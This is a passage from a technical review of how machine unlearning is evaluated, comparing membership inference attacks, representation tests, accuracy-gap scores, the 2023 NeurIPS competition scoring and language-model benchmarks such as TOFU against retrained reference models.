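The second row is the clearest case of accuracy matching while a signal remains. SCRUB came within 0.3 points of the retrained model's accuracy, but the attack still ranked unlearned photographs above unseen ones 61% of the time. With 200 photographs of each kind, chance would give the AUC a standard deviation of about three points, so 61% is unlikely to be luck. However, each row comes from a single unlearned model, and another run might leak more or less.

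In the last two rows, the accuracy gaps are almost equal, yet the attacker could identify nearly three times as many vulnerable photographs after GA+. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that when a batch mixes vulnerable and well-protected examples, its average gradient may be too weak to unlearn the vulnerable ones.

The difference between the two kinds of attack also appeared in a more accurate classifier. Researchers fine-tuned a Swin-small vision transformer on TinyImageNet to at least 84% test accuracy, then used SCRUB to unlearn 250 randomly chosen photographs. A population attack had an AUC of 49.6%, which looks like complete success, but the RULI attack reached 59.7%.

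However, their rerun of U-LiRA, using their own implementation, weakens the case. They attacked random CIFAR-10 photographs from one category and found that, averaged over ten runs, U-LiRA was right only 50.2% of the time against L1-Sparse and 53.75% against SCRUB. These leaks are much smaller than Hayes and colleagues' results imply. The shadow models in the rerun were at least 88% accurate, compared with 73% in the earlier experiment, so the rerun's models had probably memorised less. The settings and size of the unlearn set also differed. Against vulnerable photographs in a mixed unlearn set, U-LiRA's accuracy against SCRUB rose to 62.8%. These results suggest that a careful developer can leave little trace of most examples, but not of the unusual ones.

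Unlearning can also reduce accuracy on unusual examples in the retain set. SCRUB's model correctly classified 97.6% of all retained CIFAR-10 photographs, close to the retrained model's 99.8%, and its test accuracy was 1.1 points below the retrained model's. But on the vulnerable photographs in the retain set, its accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 96.2% for the retrained model. Here the average conceals the opposite failure, the loss of information the model should have kept.

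### Recognising altered photographs

A model could also match a retrained one on the exact unlearn photographs and still recognise slightly altered copies of them better. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, call this *residual knowledge*. For an unlearn photograph x with label y, they make small random changes to the image and calculate

r = P(unlearned model labels the altered copy y) / P(retrained model labels the altered copy y)

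If the unlearned model recognises 60 of 100 altered copies and the retrained model recognises 40, the ratio r is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests the unlearned model still holds some information about the photograph. On CIFAR-10, Hsu and colleagues found residual knowledge for more than 7% of the photographs to be unlearned, using changes too small for a person to notice.

The 7% figure needs a control, because two models retrained separately without the same photographs would also disagree about some altered copies, and one would often do better than the other. Only the amount by which 7% exceeds the share for such a pair is evidence of remaining influence. The test is still useful because it checks a small region around each example, while accuracy checks a single point.

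The same work gives a more direct example of accuracy matching while a signal of the removed data remains. The experiment removed half of one CIFAR-10 category, trained a population attack to distinguish retained photographs from test photographs, and counted how many of the removed photographs the attack classified as training data. The table gives all results as percentages.

| Model | Unlearn set accuracy | Test accuracy | Taken for training data |
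|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 94.8 | 99.9 |
| Retrained | 90.5 | 93.3 | 77.5 |
| Noisy fine-tuning | 89.3 | 90.7 | 96.3 |
| SCRUB | 87.6 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 86.0 | 92.0 | 81.8 |

Noisy fine-tuning trains on the retain set and adds random noise to each step. It came within 1.2 points of the retrained model's accuracy on the unlearn set, closer than SCRUB or NegGrad+. But the attack classified 96.3% of the unlearn photographs as training data, nearly as many as before unlearning. Ranking the methods by accuracy gives the reverse of the order given by the attack results. Part of the difference may come from the attack itself, because it learns a new rule for each model and might label more unseen photographs as training data for some models than for others.

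Hsu and colleagues propose a method that penalises the model for recognising altered copies of the unlearn set. When the goal is privacy, this risks making the model recognise fewer of those copies than a retrained model would, because a retrained model would still recognise many of them from what it had learned from other data.

### Information below the last layer

An image classifier turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation, and its last layer turns those numbers into label probabilities. An unlearning method can therefore meet an accuracy target by changing mainly the last layer. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) looked for this in a ResNet-50 that had to unlearn 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The target accuracy on the removed categories was 0%, and the unlearning method DUCK reached 0.9%. Its test accuracy on the other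 900 was 74.5%, compared with 75.6% for the retrained model.

They then compared the models' representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models treat the same pairs of images as similar. A CKA of 100% means the models' patterns of similarity match completely. On a separate collection of photographs and drawings of everyday objects, DUCK's model was 90.7% similar to the retrained model, but the original model was already 89.8% similar to it, so DUCK had hardly moved the representations towards those of the retrained model. All nine methods they tested produced models that resembled the original more than the retrained one.

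The original and retrained models differ so little that this test is hard to interpret. A network that never saw goldfish still learns about fins, scales and water from other photographs, so its representation stays largely the same. To make the difference larger, Kim and colleagues removed categories that closely resembled the images used for the comparison. As they increased the number of removed categories from 100 to 300, DUCK's accuracy-based score stayed high, but its representation-based score fell.

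Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Erase at the Core*, added a measure of how much information about the removed categories remains in the network's later layers. The information difference index is 1 for the original model and 0 for the retrained one. They also removed 100 ImageNet categories from a ResNet-50:

| Method | Accuracy on removed categories | Information difference index | CKA with original model |
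|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0% | 0.00 | 86.2% |
| DUCK | 0.0% | 0.54 | 90.2% |
| SCRUB | 1.2% | 0.70 | 52.6% |
| COLA | 0.0% | 0.87 | 89.3% |
| Erase at the Core | 0.0% | 0.05 | 38.7% |

COLA reached the correct accuracy of zero, but its later layers kept most of the extra information. SCRUB's representations changed a great deal but still held more of that information than DUCK's. Low similarity to the original model's representations therefore does not by itself show that a model has unlearned.

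Lee and colleagues treat lower similarity to the original model as better, and by that measure their own method does best among those that preserve reasonable test accuracy. But the retrained model's similarity was 86.2%. DUCK is closer to that value than their method, which changed the representations far more than retraining did. The information index is easier to interpret because it uses the retrained model as its zero point.

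These experiments all concern class unlearning. Removing a few thousand random photographs would barely change the overall pattern that CKA measures, and Kim and colleagues warn that CKA is too insensitive to use for individual examples. Other researchers have found that further training can restore performance that unlearning seemed to remove, which also suggests that information can remain even when accuracy does not reveal it.

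### What the tests add and what they cost

The tests detect different kinds of remaining influence, and their costs vary widely:

| Test | What it adds to accuracy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Population attack | Finds overall differences in loss or confidence | Unseen examples and a small attack classifier |
| Offline LiRA | Finds unusually high confidence in individual examples | 128 shadow models without each example, though examples can share models |
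| U-LiRA | Finds confidence that is too high or too low | 256 trained models and 10,240 unlearning runs per method in the CIFAR-10 experiment |
| RULI | Separates an example's trace from the general effects of unlearning | 90 shadow models, with unlearning runs on each |
| Altered copies | Checks recognition around each example | A retrained model and many extra predictions |
| Representation tests | Find information that the last layer hides | Access to the network's internals and usually a retrained model |

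Naderloui and colleagues estimate the computation needed to attack 1,200 examples, with 30 unlearned shadow models for each example. RULI would take about 36 times as much computation as training one shadow model, and U-LiRA about 270 times as much. RULI needs less because each shadow model covers many examples in different roles.

Measuring the representations is fast once the models exist. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, it took 38 seconds, while measuring all the accuracies on ImageNet took about 17 minutes. But the retrained model needed for the comparison took more than three days to train. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring similarity to the original model when retraining is impossible, but without a retrained model, a developer would not know how much similarity should remain.

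A developer who cannot retrain even once usually cannot train realistic shadow models either, so the population attack may be the only practical option. It can expose a method that matches accuracy but leaves unusual losses on the unlearn set. Even when the attack finds nothing, individual photographs, especially unusual ones, may still be easy to identify.

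## How does the proxy compare with checks against retrained models?

Researchers can retrain small classifiers, sometimes thousands of times, and measure how far each unlearned model is from a retrained one. They can then check whether ranking the unlearned models by their performance on unseen data gives the same order.

### Accuracy gaps and the Tug-of-War score

The simplest such check is the *accuracy gap*, the absolute difference between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracies on the same set. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* calls the gap on the unlearn set arguably the most common measure of forgetting in the literature. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues combine three gaps into the *Tug-of-War* score:

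ToW = (1 − gap on the unlearn set) × (1 − gap on the retain set) × (1 − gap on the test set)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a model that matches the retrained one on all three sets gets 1.

An experiment by Cadet and colleagues on CIFAR-100 supplies numbers for an example. Their retrained ResNet-18 scored 100% on the retain set and 55% on both the unlearn set and the test set. A method called Masked Small Gradients, which resets part of the network and retrains it on the retain set, ended at 91%, 38% and 38%:

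ToW = (1 − 0.17) × (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 0.63

The original model, at 98% on the unlearn set, gets 0.55.

A developer who checked only whether the model did equally well on the unlearn set and the test set would rate Masked Small Gradients as perfect, since its model scored 38% on both. Comparison with the retrained model shows that both scores should have been 17 points higher.

The Tug-of-War score has the same limits as any average accuracy. Zhao and Triantafillou use a variant that replaces the accuracy gap on the unlearn set with the gap in a membership inference attack's results. *AI Engram* (2026) chooses each method's settings by the original score and also measures internal representations.

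### Would the proxy have ranked the methods differently?

Cadet and colleagues tested 18 methods on nine combinations of five image datasets and two kinds of network. For each combination, they trained ten original and ten retrained models from different random starting points. Every unlearning request removed a random tenth of the training data. For each method, they made 300 attempts to find good settings before the final ten runs.

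Their CIFAR-100 results allow a rough test of the proxy. The table gives accuracies in per cent for some of the methods. The last two columns are calculated from these rounded averages, with the original model's test accuracy of 56% as the target for UIS.

| Model | Retain set | Unlearn set | Test set | Tug-of-War (higher is better) | UIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100 | 55 | 55 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
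| Fine-tuning | 98 | 55 | 54 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Convolution Transpose | 99 | 53 | 53 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| SCRUB | 97 | 50 | 53 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| NegGrad+ | 89 | 59 | 49 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Masked Small Gradients | 91 | 38 | 38 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Original | 98 | 98 | 56 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Gradient ascent | 34 | 33 | 24 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

The two scores rank these models in the same order, although only the Tug-of-War score uses the retrained model. Across all 15 methods that produced usable models, the rank correlation is about 0.98. The rankings differ clearly only for NegGrad+, which is seventh by UIS and tenth by Tug-of-War, because NegGrad+ lost accuracy on the retain set and UIS does not take that set into account.

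This agreement is encouraging but not surprising, because the target was only one point away from the retrained model's accuracy and the two scores were therefore measuring almost the same distances. That would not be true on a collection where the target was further off. Cadet and colleagues also chose each method's settings partly by how closely its accuracies matched the retrained model's. A developer without a retrained model would have to choose settings some other way, and might get different models to rank.

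The ranking also depends on what the researcher compares. Cadet and colleagues sorted the methods into three groups by how closely their accuracies matched retraining. Fine-tuning and Masked Small Gradients were in the best group in eight of the nine combinations. When they sorted by resistance to a population attack, fine-tuning was in the best group only six times, while Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose were there all nine times. A third list counted how often no other method beat a given method on both measures. Masked Small Gradients did not appear on that list, although it ranked first on the other two.

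The retrained models also provided a check on the attack. On CIFAR-100, the population attack correctly picked out the same 10% of the unlearn set in all ten retrained models, though none of them had trained on those photographs. Coin flips would do that for about one photograph in a thousand, so the attack's successes evidently depended on something about the photographs themselves. Without the retrained models, a developer might have taken those successes as proof that unlearning had failed.

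### The 2023 NeurIPS competition

In 2023, organisers of a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, compared unlearning methods against far more retrained models. The 1,121 teams were given a ResNet-18 trained to predict a person's age group from a photograph. They had to make it unlearn about 2% of its training data in at most roughly a fifth of the time that retraining would take. The organisers put all photographs of the same person in the same set, either the unlearn set or the retain set.

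To score an entry, the organisers ran it 512 times on one original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models. The score works like this:

1. For one unlearn photograph, record how confident each unlearned and each retrained model is in the right label.
2. Try many simple rules for telling the two groups of models apart, such as "unlearned if the confidence is above this threshold".
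3. Convert each rule's error rates into an estimate of ε, the limit from the definition of approximate unlearning, and keep the largest estimate.
4. Give the photograph points that halve with every increase of 0.5 in ε, and average the points over the unlearn set.

If α and β are a rule's two error rates, the estimate of ε is the larger of ln((1 − δ − α)/β) and ln((1 − δ − β)/α). A rule that misclassifies 10% of one group and 20% of the other gives an ε of about 2.1 when δ is negligible. A photograph with that ε earns a sixteenth of the points it would earn if the groups were nearly indistinguishable. The organisers averaged the points to get the F-score, then multiplied it by the unlearned model's retain and test accuracies relative to the retrained model's.

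The follow-up analysis used 1,024 models of each kind for every estimate. The most compute-intensive version repeated the estimate 20 times with fresh models, which required 20,480 retrained models. Several competition entries beat established methods such as SCRUB, though the teams had spent weeks improving their results on this score. The entry with the best F-score reset 99% of the network's weights and had the largest loss in general performance.

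The organisers then compared the F-score with the accuracy gap on the unlearn set. Several methods with similar gaps had very different F-scores, and *Are we making progress in unlearning?* concludes that the gap is not a good proxy for unlearning in the formal sense. The unseen-data proxy has the same weakness because even in the best case, when its target equals the retrained model's accuracy, it measures this same gap.

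In this experiment, the original model's test accuracy would have been a poor target. It was 96.4%, but retrained models scored only 85.6% on the unlearn set. This is probably because the test set contained people who also appeared in the training set, whereas a retrained model had seen no training photographs of the people in the unlearn set. Simple fine-tuning on the retain set left accuracy on the unlearn set at 93.6%. That would pass a one-sided rule with a target of 96.4%, but it is eight points above the retrained models' accuracy, and fine-tuning had the lowest F-score of all. A test set of new people would have given a better target.

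### Comparing the spread of outputs

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, propose a way to compare unlearned and retrained models one example at a time that needs less computation. Their measure, the *KL divergence of margins* (KLoM), uses 100 models of each kind. The margin is larger when a model gives the right label more probability relative to the others. For each example, they sort the margins of each set of models into 20 bins and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms. A score of zero means the histograms are identical. The score cannot rise much above 12, because they give empty bins a tiny probability instead of zero.

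The divergence can detect differences that average accuracy misses, as a simplified case with two bins, right and wrong, shows. Suppose 90 of 100 retrained models classify photograph A correctly and 50 classify photograph B correctly, while 50 of 100 unlearned models classify A correctly and 90 classify B correctly. Average accuracy is 70% in both groups, so the accuracy gap is zero, but the divergence is 0.37 for A and 0.51 for B.

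KLoM also detects ruined models, which U-LiRA can miss. If a model gives the same output for every input, an attacker cannot tell unlearned examples from unseen ones, so U-LiRA's accuracy falls to 50%, the ideal result. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Georgiev and colleagues brought U-LiRA close to 50% by running gradient ascent so hard that accuracy on unseen data dropped by about 20%. Accuracy-based scores would have penalised that drop, so in this case U-LiRA needs a simple check on test performance alongside it.

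Georgiev and colleagues tested 12 unlearn sets from CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet. Some were random and others were groups of similar photographs, such as dogs facing the same way. They measured KLoM on the unlearn, retain and validation sets, both on average and for the worst-matched 5% of examples. By this standard, earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged.

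### How random seeds change the result

Results also depend on which trained model a method starts from. In *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) compare two experimental designs on a smaller scale than in their 75-model study. They ran each class-unlearning method 11 times on one trained ResNet-18, then once on each of 11 ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

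The two designs disagreed most for SSD and its variant LFSSD. Both methods give the same result on every run from one model, so they look more reliable than they are. For methods that involve chance, repeated runs on one model can instead exaggerate the variation. If the results vary by five points on that model but by only one point on most others, the method will look less stable than it is. Lanyon and colleagues compared only one example of each design, so their experiment cannot show how often either error occurs.

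The competition had the same problem. Its scoring started every run from a single original model, and the follow-up found that this underestimated the winning entry, which adds no random noise of its own. The ranking of the other methods was stable when the organisers reused a large set of original models across estimates, so a careful evaluation does not need to train every model afresh for each estimate.

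A good rank on one dataset also may not carry over to another. When the organisers tested the winning entry on handwritten characters, they found no settings that worked within the small range they tried. In Cadet and colleagues' nine combinations, the same method ranked only fourth at matching the retrained model's accuracies, behind several methods that had finished below it in the contest.

When two methods score close together, a researcher can run both on the same ten trained models and look at the ten differences.

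### Language models with a known reference

It is impractical to retrain a large language model hundreds of times to score an unlearning method. Some benchmarks avoid this by fine-tuning an existing model on new text, then applying the unlearning method to remove part of that text. They also fine-tune a second copy of the original model on only the remaining text. This second copy serves as the retrained model, and producing it takes only a short fine-tuning run.

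TOFU, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them earlier. In a common version of the task, the model has to forget 10% of the data, or 400 question-answer pairs. MUSE uses news articles and books, and tests whether the model still recites the text, whether it can still answer questions about the content, and whether one can still tell that it was trained on the text.

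In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used TOFU to test the metrics themselves. They trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten, in forms such as biographies and paraphrased questions, and 30 on similar text without those facts. A good metric should give higher scores to the first group. They also checked whether a low score lasts after rounding the parameters to 4 bits, and whether an unlearned model relearns the facts faster than a model that never knew them. The table shows four of the 12 metrics, and 1 is the best possible result in every column.

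| Metric | Separates the two groups | Holds after rounding | Holds after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio (right answers against wrong ones) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Loss-based membership inference | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| ROUGE (word overlap with the true answer) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |

Extraction strength performed best overall. ROUGE was the weakest of the four at separating the groups, partly because a model can match much of an answer's wording without knowing the fact in it. Membership inference separated them well, but its result often changed after rounding, even though rounding adds no information about the forgotten authors. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this kind of test to models that handle both images and text.

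Dorna and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods. They scored forgetting higher when the model showed less memorization, and privacy higher when membership inference attacks gave similar results on the model and the reference.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Reference, never trained on the facts | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 |
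| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 |

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent and descent, forgot by far the most and had the worst privacy score. The methods with forgetting scores closest to the reference's 0.31 had the best privacy scores. This supports the idea behind the unseen-data proxy, that forgetting should stop at the level of a model that never saw the data. But SimNPO scored only 0.63 on privacy even though its average forgetting score almost exactly matched the reference's, so matching the average did not ensure good privacy.

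Even with a retrained model as a reference, the ranking of unlearning methods depended on how the measurements were combined. SimNPO came first when Dorna and colleagues averaged forgetting, privacy and general performance in a way that favours balanced results, but other formulas produced very different rankings from the same measurements. Their formula also gives the reference itself only 0.58 out of 1, because the score keeps rising when a model forgets more than the reference does.

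### Why this does not carry over to pretraining

TOFU can have a reference model because the developer knows exactly which text taught the model about the invented authors. In pretraining, when a language model first learns from a huge text collection, a fact about a real person may appear in thousands of documents, in different words and languages. A developer would have to find them all to determine what a model without them would know. WMDP, a benchmark on hazardous knowledge, works directly on existing models and has no such reference.

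When the model learned the data also matters. The invented authors are the last thing it learns before unlearning begins, while pretraining data may have been followed by a great deal of other text. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues cite research in which examples that a model saw only early in training were less exposed to attacks than examples it saw recently. A method that removes a fresh layer of fine-tuning might therefore work much worse on older material, or have much less to remove.

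The references are also small. Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics on a model with about a billion parameters and a few thousand questions. Their results are good evidence about which metrics to distrust, since a metric that fails when the truth is known is unlikely to do better in other cases. They are weaker evidence that a method that succeeds on TOFU will remove a real person's data from a large commercial model.

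### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

If retraining is too expensive, a developer may still be able to predict what it would have produced. *Data attribution* estimates how much each training example affects a model's output on a given input. Georgiev and colleagues build an unlearning method on it, called Datamodel Matching:

1. Before any request arrives, train many models on random halves of the training data and record their outputs.
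2. For each input x, fit a linear formula in which a weight β<sub>i</sub>(x) estimates how much the output on x changes when training example i is included.
3. When a request arrives, start from the original model's output f(x) and subtract the weights of the examples in the unlearn set U: h(x) = f(x) − Σ<sub>i∈U</sub> β<sub>i</sub>(x).
4. Fine-tune the original model until its outputs are close to h(x) on the unlearn set and on a sample of the retain set.

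Suppose the original model has a margin of 6 on an unusual photograph. The photograph's own weight is 3.5, and a similar one in the same request contributes 0.5, so the predicted margin after retraining is 2. For a typical photograph with the same original margin but a total weight of 0.2, the predicted margin is 5.8. The unseen-data proxy cannot distinguish these cases because it sets one target for the whole set.

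Having a target for each example also makes it easier to choose when to stop training. Under SCRUB, many examples reached the right level and then overshot it as training continued. When Georgiev and colleagues fine-tuned towards the outputs of real retrained models, examples that had reached the right level mostly stayed there. The fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, and predicted outputs worked nearly as well as real ones.

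The first step takes the most computation. The main experiments used 20,000 models. If training on half the data takes half the computation, that equals about 10,000 full retraining runs, so the method would save computation only for a developer who expected thousands of requests. Georgiev and colleagues found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, which lowers the figure to about 500 runs. They also ran a faster attribution method called TRAK with 300 saved models. Its predictions were less accurate, but it still beat the earlier unlearning methods. All these experiments used classifiers with few categories, and the computation required grows with the number of outputs to predict.

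*Twin machine unlearning* proposes a method that takes less computation. The developer further trains a copy of the original model on held-out examples that the original never saw. Unlearning those examples from the copy is a twin problem with a known answer, which is the original model itself. The developer uses this twin to train a small predictor, which learns from the copy's behaviour on an example whether a model that never saw it would classify it correctly. The developer then applies the predictor to the real unlearn set to estimate which photographs a retrained model would get right.

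The prediction is reliable only to the extent that the two problems are similar. The copy was trained on the held-out examples at the end of its training, while the original model was trained on the unlearn set throughout. Held-out photographs of ordinary cats would also give the predictor little information about a request with many rare or mislabelled ones.

| Check | Extra training | What the developer learns |
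|---|---|---|
| Unseen-data proxy | None | One target accuracy for the whole unlearn set |
| Twin machine unlearning | Further training on held-out data and a small predictor | A guess for each example, right or wrong |
| Datamodel Matching | 1,000 to 20,000 models on half the data, or a few hundred saved models with TRAK | A predicted output for each example, reusable for later requests |
| Accuracy gap or Tug-of-War | At least one retrained model, preferably ten or more | How far the average accuracies are from retraining |
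| KLoM | 100 retrained and 100 original models | How far the spread of outputs is from retraining, for each example |
| Competition score | 512 to 1,024 retrained models per estimate | How easily an attacker can tell the two kinds of model apart, for each example |

For a single request, one full retraining run takes much less compute than building an accurate set of attribution weights, and it fully solves the problem. Attribution makes sense for a developer who expects many requests, or for a researcher who wants to test many unlearn sets on the same data.

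### An experiment that would test the proxy directly

None of these studies set out to test whether the proxy ranks methods in the same order as retraining does. The calculation from Cadet and colleagues' table covers one collection and one network, with settings chosen using the retrained models. The competition tested the accuracy gap, which requires retraining.

In a direct test, the researcher would choose every method's settings and stopping point using only the original model and unseen validation data, as a developer would. The researcher would then rank the methods twice, once by test accuracy at the target or by UIS, and once by Tug-of-War and KLoM against retrained models. Separating real disagreements from chance would require at least ten original models and about 100 retrained models for each unlearn set, which is feasible on CIFAR-10.

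The unlearn sets should include random photographs and the hard cases: part of a category, all the photographs of one person, and the examples with the highest memorization scores. The amount of data removed should vary too, because the target changes as more is removed. The researcher should also rank the original model and a deliberately ruined one, since a useful score for random unlearning has to put both near the bottom.
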